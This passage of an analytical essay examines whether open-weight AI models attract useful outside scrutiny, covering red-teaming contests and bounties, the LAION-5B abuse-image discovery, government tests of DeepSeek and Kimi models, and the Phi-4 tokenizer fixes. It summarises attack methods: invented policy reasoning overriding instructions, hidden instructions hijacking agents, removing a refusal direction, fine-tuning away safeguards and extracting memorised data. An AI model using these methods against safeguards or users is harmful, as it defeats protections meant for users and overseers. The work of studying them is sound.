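Judging reports also takes expertise, which can be harder to provide than time. Judges sometimes had to know whether a chemical was dangerous, or whether content that was offensive in one country was acceptable in another. They also had trouble assessing answers in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day they accepted only reports in English, according to CSET. That was understandable, but it discouraged the variety that makes a large group of searchers useful, since people are unlikely to report a flaw that appears only in Korean if the contest accepts only English.

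McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. They also recommend public examples of successful reports, tools that let participants label the model's answers, and a reputation system that filters out people whose claims don't match their data. The curl project's maintainers faced a similar problem, but they could usually tell whether a reported bug was real by examining the code, whereas the GRT2 judges often had to decide what counted as harm before judging whether the model had caused it.

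### OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge

A year later, OpenAI ran a much larger contest. It released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025 and invited the public to find new safety problems in the smaller one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced a $500,000 prize fund and said that gpt-oss-20b needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. Many people could therefore run it on their own computers. Entries were open for three weeks on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

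The rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) let each team submit up to five problems. Judges scored each problem from 0 to 10 on severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. For novelty, a duplicate of a known vulnerability scored 0, a simple variation 1 and a "substantially new pathway" 5. Only a breakthrough that opened a new class of vulnerabilities could score 10. Because novelty was only one of the five scales, a prize doesn't by itself show how new a finding was.

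The topics of interest were mostly complex safety problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they included deception, sabotage, hidden motivations and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly.

More than 5,900 people joined OpenAI's red-teaming challenge on gpt-oss, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research centre MCML. A participant, ndurner, put the number of submissions at over 600 in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Some people worked in teams, but many who joined must never have submitted anything.

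The rules named seven judges, four of them from outside OpenAI, and gave them 16 days to review the submissions. If they had divided 600 submissions equally, each judge would have had about 86 to read. Every submission could report up to five problems, so mistakes could easily get past the judges. In a later report, ndurner, one of the fifteen teams chosen to present at the closing workshop, corrected an error in its original submission that had reversed the direction of one result.

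The successful entries covered different problems. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, said it was one of the ten winners. Its entry concerned weaknesses that matter when a model is part of an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The MCML team studied ways around safeguards that depend on a model reasoning about whether to comply. ndurner's favourite entry, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., showed that adding made-up reasoning about policy to a user's request could override the model's real instructions.

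OpenAI promised to publish a report after the contest and a set of tests based on the validated findings. Such tests could help other developers even if gpt-oss-20b never changed. The report would be the natural place to state how many findings were genuine, how many were new to OpenAI and what the company did about them. ndurner's account of the workshop mentions no change to the model.

Readers can see which advice from OpenAI's invited reviewers led to changes, which is hard to do for the 600 contest entries. Before the release, three outside groups examined how the company had tested whether attackers could retrain gpt-oss for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI says it adopted many of their recommendations and lists them in its documentation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this method and recorded how OpenAI responded. For example, OpenAI published results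 for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing requests, but did not publish clear criteria for when a model's capabilities count as "High".

### Who sets the scope

OpenAI justified the contest with an argument very close to Linus's Law, saying that the search for hidden vulnerabilities benefits from "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles". But participants could not choose what to look for. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asked who decides which risks matter, what counts as evidence and whether the findings affect any decision. Weedon, who previously led red-teaming at the games company Niantic, welcomed the contest but thought it might turn out to be "accountability theater".

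She objected mainly to the contest's emphasis on novelty. It did not focus on well-known harms, such as sexual images of children, misinformation, or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Finding new flaws does not help people harmed by known ones. OpenAI also did not make clear which vulnerabilities it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. She wanted the company to explain how it chose which risks to reduce, and whether findings led to real changes or only to more documentation.

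The novelty rule has a reasonable defence. A company that pays for duplicates will receive many of them, as the GRT2 judges discovered, and it is hard to judge whether outsiders add anything without knowing which findings are new. But Weedon is right that a contest designed this way provides little evidence of whether a model is becoming safer. She was writing two days after the launch, so her criticism covers the contest's design and not how OpenAI handled the results.

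Later research supports her point about scope. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions given to testers varied widely. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and had an AI model follow each one. The model made 100 attacks per version on each of five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500.

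The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". Their attackers were AI models, and people may respond differently to the same wording. Still, a $50,000 prize probably influences what people look for at least as much as the length of an instruction does.

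Competition also gives contestants a reason to withhold their findings until it is too late for rivals to build on them. In the gpt-oss challenge, teams kept their findings private until the deadline, and the time of submission mattered if two teams found the same thing. Raymond's volunteers, by contrast, shared what they had found, so one person could explain a fault that another had only noticed.

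### Contests and bounties on closed models

OpenAI had already asked the public for feedback on a closed model, in a month-long contest that opened when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules* offered prizes of $500 in credits for its programming interface and gave weight to new feedback. The contest drew over 1,500 submissions, but few reported anything new to the company's own testers.

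This result is the most direct evidence from these contests on whether outsiders find flaws a developer would have missed, and it is discouraging. However, a third of the marks were for risks that could arise in ordinary use, without anyone attacking the model. People trying out a new chatbot tend to notice the same obvious problems, which a team of testers has probably noticed too. The result may be better evidence about casual testing than about closed models, and it doesn't show what skilled searchers with access to the weights would have found.

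For some time OpenAI also excluded flaws in its models from its main bug bounty. According to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, the programme opened in April 2023 and covered areas such as cloud services and connections to other companies' software. Problems and biases in the language models themselves, the flaws most relevant here, did not qualify, so the thousands of people who could search OpenAI's products for bugs were not paid to report them.

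OpenAI later offered bounties for particular flaws in its models. For GPT-5, a closed model released in 2025, it invited people with relevant experience to apply to test the model's biological and chemical safeguards. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions. One remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker, and the bounty addresses this problem by paying for a method that works repeatedly. It also limits the search to approved applicants and to questions OpenAI has chosen.

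OpenAI has since opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security vulnerabilities. *Proposal*, a post on the company's user forum, points out that such problems can be hard to reproduce, because a model may misbehave only once in a hundred attempts and ChatGPT users can't be sure which version they are talking to. People with the weights can run the same version as often as they like, so open release could make reports easier to verify even if it didn't lead to more of them.

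The largest of these contests by number of attempts tested AI agents. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful actions, and succeeded about 62,000 times, or once in every 29 attempts. Prizes totalled $171,800. Determined people could therefore still get past the safeguards on many models, but the number of successes is not a count of separate flaws, because one good trick may work hundreds of times on several models and the organisers had chosen the harmful actions in advance.

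Smaller groups of invited testers have also found flaws in closed models, leading to fixes. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers found wording that got past the safeguards against sexually explicit pictures in DALL-E, an image generator. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Other testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, and OpenAI used their data to develop protections against this. OpenAI chose to publish these examples about its own testing, so they can't show how often such testing succeeds, but they do show that outsiders can find new flaws and see them fixed without public access to the weights.

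### What entrants did with the weights

A contest on an open model supports the case for open weights only if entrants used the weights to find flaws they couldn't have found otherwise. In GRT2, which tested the open model OLMo, most of the reports that the judges accepted relied on a simple web page where participants typed prompts and read the answers. McGregor and colleagues report that participants lacked tools that use the weights to design attacks. Most of the successful entrants could therefore have done the same work on a closed model.

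The gpt-oss rules allowed people to study the model's internals as well as its answers, and at least one entry presented at the workshop did so. Ye and Jasmine C. trained a small program to recognise from the model's internal activity whether the model was processing a user's message or its own reasoning. When they added their invented policy to a message, the program classified it as the model's own reasoning. This is a plausible explanation of why the attack worked, and a developer could use it to look for a remedy.

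The attack needed only a prompt, and it also worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. So access to the weights may have helped more in explaining this flaw than in finding it. The explanation is still a benefit, since complex safety problems are often harder to understand than to find, but users of closed models can benefit from it too.

Other entrants, including ndurner, ran the model on machines they controlled but mainly studied its answers, so the flaws they found may also have been discoverable through an API.

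The gpt-oss contest rules also banned retraining the model or altering its weights, so contestants could not submit the kind of finding for which access to the weights matters most. OpenAI had already done such tests itself, and it was sensible to avoid rewarding people for making dangerous versions. But the ban on fine-tuning removed much of what might have made the contest different from one on a closed model.

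### Why no contest isolates openness

None of these contests had people carry out the same search with and without access to the model's weights. Comparing different contests can't replace such a test, because they differed in almost everything else.

| | Model | Access | Scale | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT contest, 2022 | Closed | The chatbot | Over 1,500 submissions | $500 in credits each |
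| GRT2, 2024 | Fully open | Mostly prompts through a web page | 495 people, 200 reports | $7,400 paid |
| Gray Swan and UK institute, 2025 | 22 unnamed models | Prompts | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Open-weight | Prompts and internals, but no retraining | Over 600 submissions | $500,000 fund |

If the gpt-oss entries contained more new findings than the ChatGPT ones, openness would be only one possible reason. The prizes were also far larger, the judges asked for different things, and people had had almost three more years to learn how to attack language models.

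A better contest would randomly assign volunteer teams to three groups, all testing the same model. The first group could only prompt the model, the second could also examine its internals, and the third could do both and fine-tune it. All teams would have the same time, computing power and prizes, and the judges would not know which group had sent each report. Before the contest, the developer would deposit a list of the flaws it already knew about, so that others could check which reported flaws were new.

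The design would also need a second group using only prompts, because any extra group finds flaws the first one missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second prompt-only group finds 10 flaws the first missed, while a group of the same size with access to the weights finds 15 such flaws. The gain from access would be five flaws, not 15, because another prompt-only group would have added 10 anyway. The value of that gain would depend heavily on whether those five were serious and whether anyone could fix them.

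The developer could run this contest without releasing the model, by letting the teams work with the weights on its own computers. That would measure how much access to the weights helps a fixed group of people find flaws over a few weeks. Open release also allows people who would never have applied to search for years, so even a well-designed contest could miss a flaw that someone discovers later while working on something else.

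## Who studies open models, and what they have found

Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can examine the model without an invitation, a deadline or a list of approved topics. Supporters of open release expect this to attract people whom no contest would have reached. That depends on how many of those who download a model then examine it, and on whether they can afford to.

### Using a model and examining it

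Most people who run open models seem to want a tool they can control, judging by *Open AI in the Wild*, a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into topics, then chose those about what members mean by openness, why they use or avoid open models, and how they solve problems together. One researcher then analysed a sample of the most discussed posts by theme (the paper gives the sample size as 134 in one passage and 124 in another). About 5,650 people commented on these posts, 9% of everyone who had commented in the forum, and at least half of them did so only once.

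Members gave several reasons for choosing open models. Some had seen a company change a model behind an API without notice and break their software. Others wanted to keep private material on their own machines, including a member who used models in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. Experiments were cheap once someone had bought the hardware. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest API. Many wanted models that refuse fewer requests, so they could write horror stories or do erotic role-play.

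These reasons have little to do with finding flaws and getting them fixed, but members do examine models along the way. When someone posted impressive test results, experienced members asked whether the poster had picked favourable tests, and others reported that highly praised models had failed their own tests. Several people pooled their measurements of how much quality a model loses when its weights are compressed. After repeated trouble with incompatible file formats, members backed a new standard format, and one of them started a more stable version of a popular program for running models. This is the kind of work Raymond described, but it mostly concerned quality and compatibility, and much of it was about the software around the models.

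Unlike safety researchers, some members want weaker safeguards. Replies to one post about what Google should change in its next open model suggested looser content filters, among other things. Members saw the freedom to remove safeguards as a benefit of open models and thought bad actors would exist with or without them. Such users may well discover that a safeguard is easy to remove, but they have no reason to report it as a flaw.

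The study didn't measure how many people look for safety problems. The researchers read the posts with the most comments, and a careful report of unsafe behaviour may attract few comments or appear somewhere else.

Users also spread their attention unevenly, so even a highly capable open model can get little scrutiny. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out. Yet in its first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. *Open AI in the Wild* describes earlier research which found that users of open models move on whenever a better one appears, much as bounty hunters move to new programmes.

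### Research that needs the weights

Research that outsiders could not have done without the weights would be a better sign of a wider pool of researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that weights are essential for several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety. Researchers who have the weights can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Having the weights also lets researchers work without filters that would spoil their results. A team simulating human behavior, for example, may need a model to produce the toxic remarks that real people make.

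This argument is about the kinds of research, not the number of papers. A count of safety papers that use open weights would help only if it separated papers that needed the weights from those that used an open model because it was free.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that wider scrutiny, especially by people from groups that suffer a particular harm, reveals problems that developers have missed. The works they cite for this are persuasive but largely concern closed commercial products. In one, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent photographs to companies' face-analysis services in 2018 and found that the services misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. This is good evidence that it helps to have a varied group of people looking for flaws, but it doesn't show that they need access to a model's weights.

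### The cost of examining Kimi K3

Many people whom the licence allows to study the largest models can't afford to run them. Kimi K3, whose announcement preceded the July 2026 open letter, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Many accelerators, the chips that run AI models, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them just to hold the parameters (1,400 / 80 = 17.5).

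The real files are somewhat larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download at 1.56 terabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 accelerators. Moonshot used a 4-bit format that adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains that Moonshot also left some parts of the model, including the attention layers, out of the 4-bit format. These parts probably account for most of the remaining difference.

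Running the model takes more memory than storing it. The day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack (2026) ran K3 on 32 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at a rental price of $64 an hour. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight newer chips with much more memory each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for people who want to serve the model to others.

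At Hyperstack's price, 100 hours of experiments would cost $6,400, more than most hobbyists can afford but within reach of a funded research group. Anyone who only wants to send prompts can do so much more cheaply through Moonshot's own API, which charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Sending 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens and getting answers of 1,000 tokens each, including the model's reasoning, would cost $15 + $150 = $165, less than three hours' rent for the hardware. The high cost therefore falls mainly on people who want to look inside the model or change it, and open weights matter most to them.

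Retraining a model takes even more hardware than running it. Standard methods for adjusting every weight keep about 16 bytes of data per weight during training. For K3, that would be 45 terabytes, which would take 560 accelerators to hold. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights, but the researcher still needs enough to load the whole model.

*Open AI in the Wild* repeats an older finding about open-source projects, that volunteers coordinate well around things that are cheap to copy and run. Unlike source code, K3 is expensive to copy and run, though volunteers can partly get round this. On r/LocalLLaMA, one member lacked the computing power to apply a new training method to larger models, so others donated theirs and produced versions with up to 30 billion parameters. Other companies can also host an open model and sell access to it, which helps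 when the developer runs short of capacity. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot ran out of capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of K3's launch. But a host's customers can do only what the host allows, which may be little more than Moonshot's own API permits.

Researchers can also study smaller models, or compress a large one until it fits on their hardware. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits easily on a single accelerator. Compression changes the model slightly, and the r/LocalLLaMA study notes that volunteers often published compressed versions without measuring how far these differed from the originals. Both approaches make research affordable, but someone then has to show that the results also hold for the full-sized model.

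### Illegal images in LAION-5B

One of the most serious flaws an outsider has found in open AI was in a dataset. In March 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images on the web, with captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion, among others, trained image generators on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. Thiel thought the true number was higher, partly because many of the links no longer worked.

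Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel couldn't look through the dataset himself. He picked out candidates using LAION's published scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He then had the links checked against databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a Canadian child protection organisation helped verify the results. Few people with copies of the dataset could have done this legally, and even fewer would have known how to do it.

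The search method mattered more than the number of people with access. About one entry in 1.8 million was on Thiel's list, so a person who looked at a million entries at random would have had a 42% chance of finding at least one. Fingerprints made the search practical. The discovery still came about 20 months after publication, although developers were training models on the data during that time. Heartbleed, which anyone could have found by reading the code, remained there for 27 months.

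Outsiders needed the training data to make this discovery. Someone who had only the weights of Stable Diffusion might have become suspicious of the pictures it produced, but couldn't have traced them to particular entries in the data. The case therefore supports fully open release rather than the release of weights alone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that other research needs the training data too. Researchers use it to check whether a model exaggerates the biases in its data, and whether a high test score is genuine or the test questions were in the data.

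The discovery does not show that LAION-5B was worse than the data behind closed image generators. Outsiders cannot search that data, so it could contain similar images without their knowing. The studies of software had the same problem, since a well-examined program could look worse than a neglected one.

### What makes a model refuse

Research on models' internal representations gives the strongest case for open weights. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded these numbers while models read harmful requests, which they normally refuse, and harmless ones, which they answer. The difference between the averages for the two groups gave a direction, which is a pattern of increases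 and decreases across the numbers. Removing this pattern made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones as well.

They got this result in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. It is important for developers because it shows that, even after expensive safety training, refusal depended on one simple feature that anyone with the weights could remove. *Open AI in the Wild* cites the paper as an example of outsiders discovering that safeguards are brittle. But people who want a model that never refuses can also use the paper's method to make one cheaply.

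Nobody could have done this experiment through an ordinary API. A company could have done it on its own model, and Anthropic and others employ people for such research. But this work came out of a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, who could test models from several competing developers without asking any of them. In this case, open release let in people who would otherwise have been shut out. It is harder to show that no company already knew the result, since companies don't publish everything they learn about their own safeguards.

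### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have also examined open models. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models alongside four American ones. It tried to hijack agents, for example by hiding instructions in material the agents would read while working for a user. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents that used leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

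The result on hijacking is probably more important than the one on jailbreaks, because criminals who have the weights can remove the safeguards. A company that builds an honest product on a model leaves the safeguards in place, but hijacking still threatens it and its customers. NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, also warned that criminals could remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, although it found that this later model might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models.

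Testers could have found both weaknesses through an API. The weights were more useful for studying censorship. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. A user of DeepSeek's app can't easily tell whether this comes from the model or from a filter in the app. TechRepublic points out that people can run the weights without the app, so the bias appears to be in the model itself. Developers who build on the model therefore can't avoid it just by choosing a different host.

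CAISI later used a larger set of questions and found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of such claims in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. A team that tested only in English would have missed most of the problem. This supports the case for having a variety of people look for flaws, but they could have asked the same questions through an API.

CAISI (2026) also checked DeepSeek's claims about its newer V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, and some of the questions were not public. It ran V4 Pro on cloud accelerators and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. Because it had the weights, CAISI could be sure which version it was testing and did not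 have to send unpublished questions to a Chinese company's servers.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government has an interest in the results of its DeepSeek tests. CAISI's September 2025 announcement quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Other researchers can check some of the results by downloading the DeepSeek models and repeating the tests that use public questions, but they can't repeat the tests that CAISI keeps private.

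British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. They found this weakness without an open release, but their results were less precise than for other models because K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks.

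### Flaws found through an API

Outsiders without special access have also found serious flaws in closed models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes stopped and produced text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. The researchers spent about $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages.

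The team made this discovery without access to ChatGPT's weights, but open resources helped them confirm it. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers searched for the passages in a very large collection of web text, much of it from public datasets. A long passage that matched word for word was almost certainly memorised. They had also practised on open models whose training data they could check directly. Open models and datasets can therefore help people find flaws in closed models.

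Changing a model doesn't always require access to its weights either. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples removed much of the safety training from both models. Harmless data also weakened it, though less. Tse and colleagues list among the risks of open-weight models that a downstream developer may weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it. Kapoor and colleagues note that the problem also affects closed models whose owners allow fine-tuning. The flaw is arguably worse in open models, where no developer can check the result, but researchers could have discovered it without open models.

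The table sorts these findings by the minimum access needed to make them. The people who made them often had more.

| Least access needed | Finding | Could outsiders have found it without open release? |
|---|---|---|
| API | ChatGPT reveals memorised training text | Yes, and they did, though public datasets helped to confirm it |
| API | DeepSeek agents obey hidden malicious instructions | Yes |
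| API with fine-tuning | Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards | Yes, if the owner offers fine-tuning |
| Weights | Refusal depends on a single internal direction | Only if a company let them inspect its model |
| Weights | DeepSeek's censorship is in the model itself | Probably not with confidence |
| Training data | LAION-5B links to images of child abuse | No, and the weights would not have been enough |

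These cases illustrate different kinds of access but are not a representative sample, so the table can't show what share of all flaws can be found only with open weights. It does suggest that dividing models into open and closed is too crude, because three of the six findings needed only access that some closed developers already sell, and one needed much more than most open developers release. Nearly all the finders were trained researchers or government staff. Most of the productive reporters of software vulnerabilities also seem to have been professionals.

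### From small models to the most capable

A flaw in an open model matters to the people who use that model, even if no other model shares it. But supporters often claim that research on open models makes AI safer in general, which requires the findings to apply to larger or closed models too. Some do. For example, attacks that researchers developed on open models have also worked on closed ones.

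The result about refusal held across all the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. K3 is 39 times larger than that largest model, although it uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. This consistency is a good reason to look for the same weakness in larger models, but it doesn't prove that they have it. K3 also reasons before every answer, which might make the way it decides whether to refuse more complicated. A company can repeat the experiment on its own model quite cheaply, so the method may be more valuable to it than the original result.

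Research on memorised text shows that results from open models can fail to carry over to other models. Techniques that had extracted a lot of training text from open models extracted hardly any from ChatGPT, because its additional training as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers discovered that ChatGPT had memorised a lot only because they went on to design an attack specifically for it. Without that attack, they would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

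Dangerous abilities are the hardest to study in open models, because researchers can't examine an ability that a model doesn't have. In the tests by UK AISI / CAISI, K3 didn't take full control of the target program in any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the American models completed 28.5. Researchers therefore couldn't use K3 to find out whether safeguards still hold in a model that can reliably write such exploits.

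Test scores may also understate the gap between open and closed models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's finding that this gap was larger on one of its tests than on its narrow cyber tasks. He thinks this suggests that open models sometimes cope less well with problems unlike those they were trained on. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's results for V4 Pro suggest the same.

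CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. If open models stay that far behind, people who study only open models will be able to examine a new ability about eight months after the leading companies can. Their findings may still be useful, since many people will be running open models and the companies may still be training their own models in similar ways.

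## Whether flaws in open models get repaired

Curl's maintainers took about a month to publish a fix for the serious flaw that a researcher reported in September 2026, and users then had to install it. In an open-source project, outsiders can also do much of the repair. Anyone can copy the code, correct it and submit the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can merge into the original. If the maintainers refuse the change or have lost interest in the project, the outsider can start a fork, an independent version that others can keep developing.

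Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, describe pull requests and forks as the core social tools of open-source development. They argue that neither is possible for an AI model if its developer has released only the weights.

### Changing code and changing weights

Nobel and colleagues give the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD, which maintain the parts of the Linux kernel that support their own chips. Both companies regularly send improvements to the main project, and everyone who runs Linux on those chips benefits. This works because the maintainers can read a proposed change and predict what it will do. But Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently propose an improvement to a model without understanding how the change would affect its behaviour, and that this understanding requires the training data.

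Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes her copy of a model on a few thousand frank answers to stop it flattering users. Training makes small changes to a huge number of weights, and the developer could not tell what those changes do by reading a list of them. The developer could only test the new version, and might not test for a behaviour that the volunteer had accidentally made worse. Such accidents are a real risk, since even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safeguards. If a second volunteer has fixed a different flaw in another copy, the developer also has no reliable way to combine the two sets of weights and keep both fixes.

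A fine-tuned copy looks more like a fork, because its owner can publish it without asking the developer. But Nobel and colleagues argue that it can't develop independently the way forked software can. Apple could build Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from open-source projects because it had their source code. They say no outsider could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta had not released the training data. Training loses information as it compresses the data into weights, so nobody can reconstruct the data from the weights. The owner of a fine-tuned copy also has to repeat the changes whenever the developer releases a better model.

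A company that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the original developer to fix it, much as a customer of a closed model would.

Nobel and colleagues overlook that people can send the developer training examples instead of altered weights. The developer can read the examples, reject the bad ones and use the rest in the next round of training. For a complex safety problem, this is probably the closest counterpart to a pull request. However, it doesn't require open weights. OpenAI's outside testers, for example, did not need the weights to supply the data that OpenAI used to counter GPT-4o's voice imitation.

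Outsiders can do much more if the developer also releases the training data, the training code and the settings used in training. They can remove or add documents, change the model's design and train a new model that no longer depends on the old one, which would be a true fork. They can also look for the cause of a flaw. For example, Nobel and colleagues mention that chatbots overuse the word "delve", possibly because the training data contains formal Nigerian English. Outsiders would need the data to check this explanation.

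The cost of training limits how many people can use this freedom. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, although the hardware to run it rents for about $4 an hour. A programmer can often rebuild a program and see within minutes whether a fix works, but someone who suspects that certain documents cause a model's bad behaviour may have to pay for a new training run to be sure, or experiment on a much smaller model and hope the result carries over.

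Published training data can also help people check a repair, because they can test their search methods against it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic way to list the topics a model refuses to discuss. They first tried it on Tulu 3, whose published safety training data covers 36 such topics, and it found at least 30. They could then use it on models with secret training data, knowing roughly how much it was likely to miss.

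### The Phi-4 fixes

The best evidence that outsiders can repair open-weight models comes from the small files that accompany the weights. One of these, the tokeniser, determines how to split text into tokens, the units a model processes. Some tokens are special markers, such as those for the end of a document or a speaker's turn. Another file, the chat template, arranges messages and markers in the pattern the model learned in training. People can read and edit these files much like source code, and a mistake in them can spoil the answers of an otherwise good model.

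Microsoft's Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, had several such mistakes. On 10 January 2025, Daniel and Michael Han (2025), who develop the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, announced in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* that they had found and fixed four bugs. According to their post, Phi-4's files signaled the end of an answer with the end-of-document marker instead of the end-of-turn marker. Willison (2025) wrote in *11th January 2025* that this explained the odd endings he had been seeing on the model's answers.

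The files also used the end-of-document marker as padding, the filler that makes training examples equally long. Fine-tuning software ignores padding when it calculates a model's errors, so it would also ignore the marker at the real end of an answer, and the fine-tuned model might never learn to stop. A third mistake was that the chat template always added the opening of the model's reply, even if the software running the model had not requested it.

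The Hans published corrected copies straight away, so people could use a repaired Phi-4 before Microsoft acted. Nobody outside the company could have done this for a closed model. The Hans also reported that their version scored at least as well as Microsoft's on a public leaderboard. But they had also converted the model to a different architecture, so the scores don't show how much the fixes contributed.

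A Microsoft engineer opened a pull request with the suggested changes, ran extra tests to make sure that the model had not lost any ability, and then merged them, according to *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a discussion in Phi-4's official repository. So developers of open-weight models can accept pull requests, at least for files that a person can read. The Hans say they had previously worked with Google and Meta on bugs in the Gemma and Llama models.

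However, the process was slow. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a user thanked Microsoft but complained that it had taken almost a month to apply changes that Unsloth had publicised widely. The user thought that many people had a faulty copy and would probably never update it. Some people learned of the fix only informally. In *Update*, eleius told the maintainer of a converted copy that Microsoft had merged the changes the day before. The maintainer had already made all of them except the one to padding, but had no automatic system to rely on.

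The official repair also introduced a new fault. Before the merge, a commenter asked whether changing the markers could make answers incoherent. The Microsoft engineer replied that the team was testing for this, because the model had seen the end-of-document marker during its initial training. Soon after the merge, ben-ubi reported in *Intermittent nonsensical output* that the new version sometimes gave a correct answer and then continued with nonsense. When asked for the capital of France, it answered Paris and went on to a physics problem in Hindi. The suggested fix was to let either marker end an answer.

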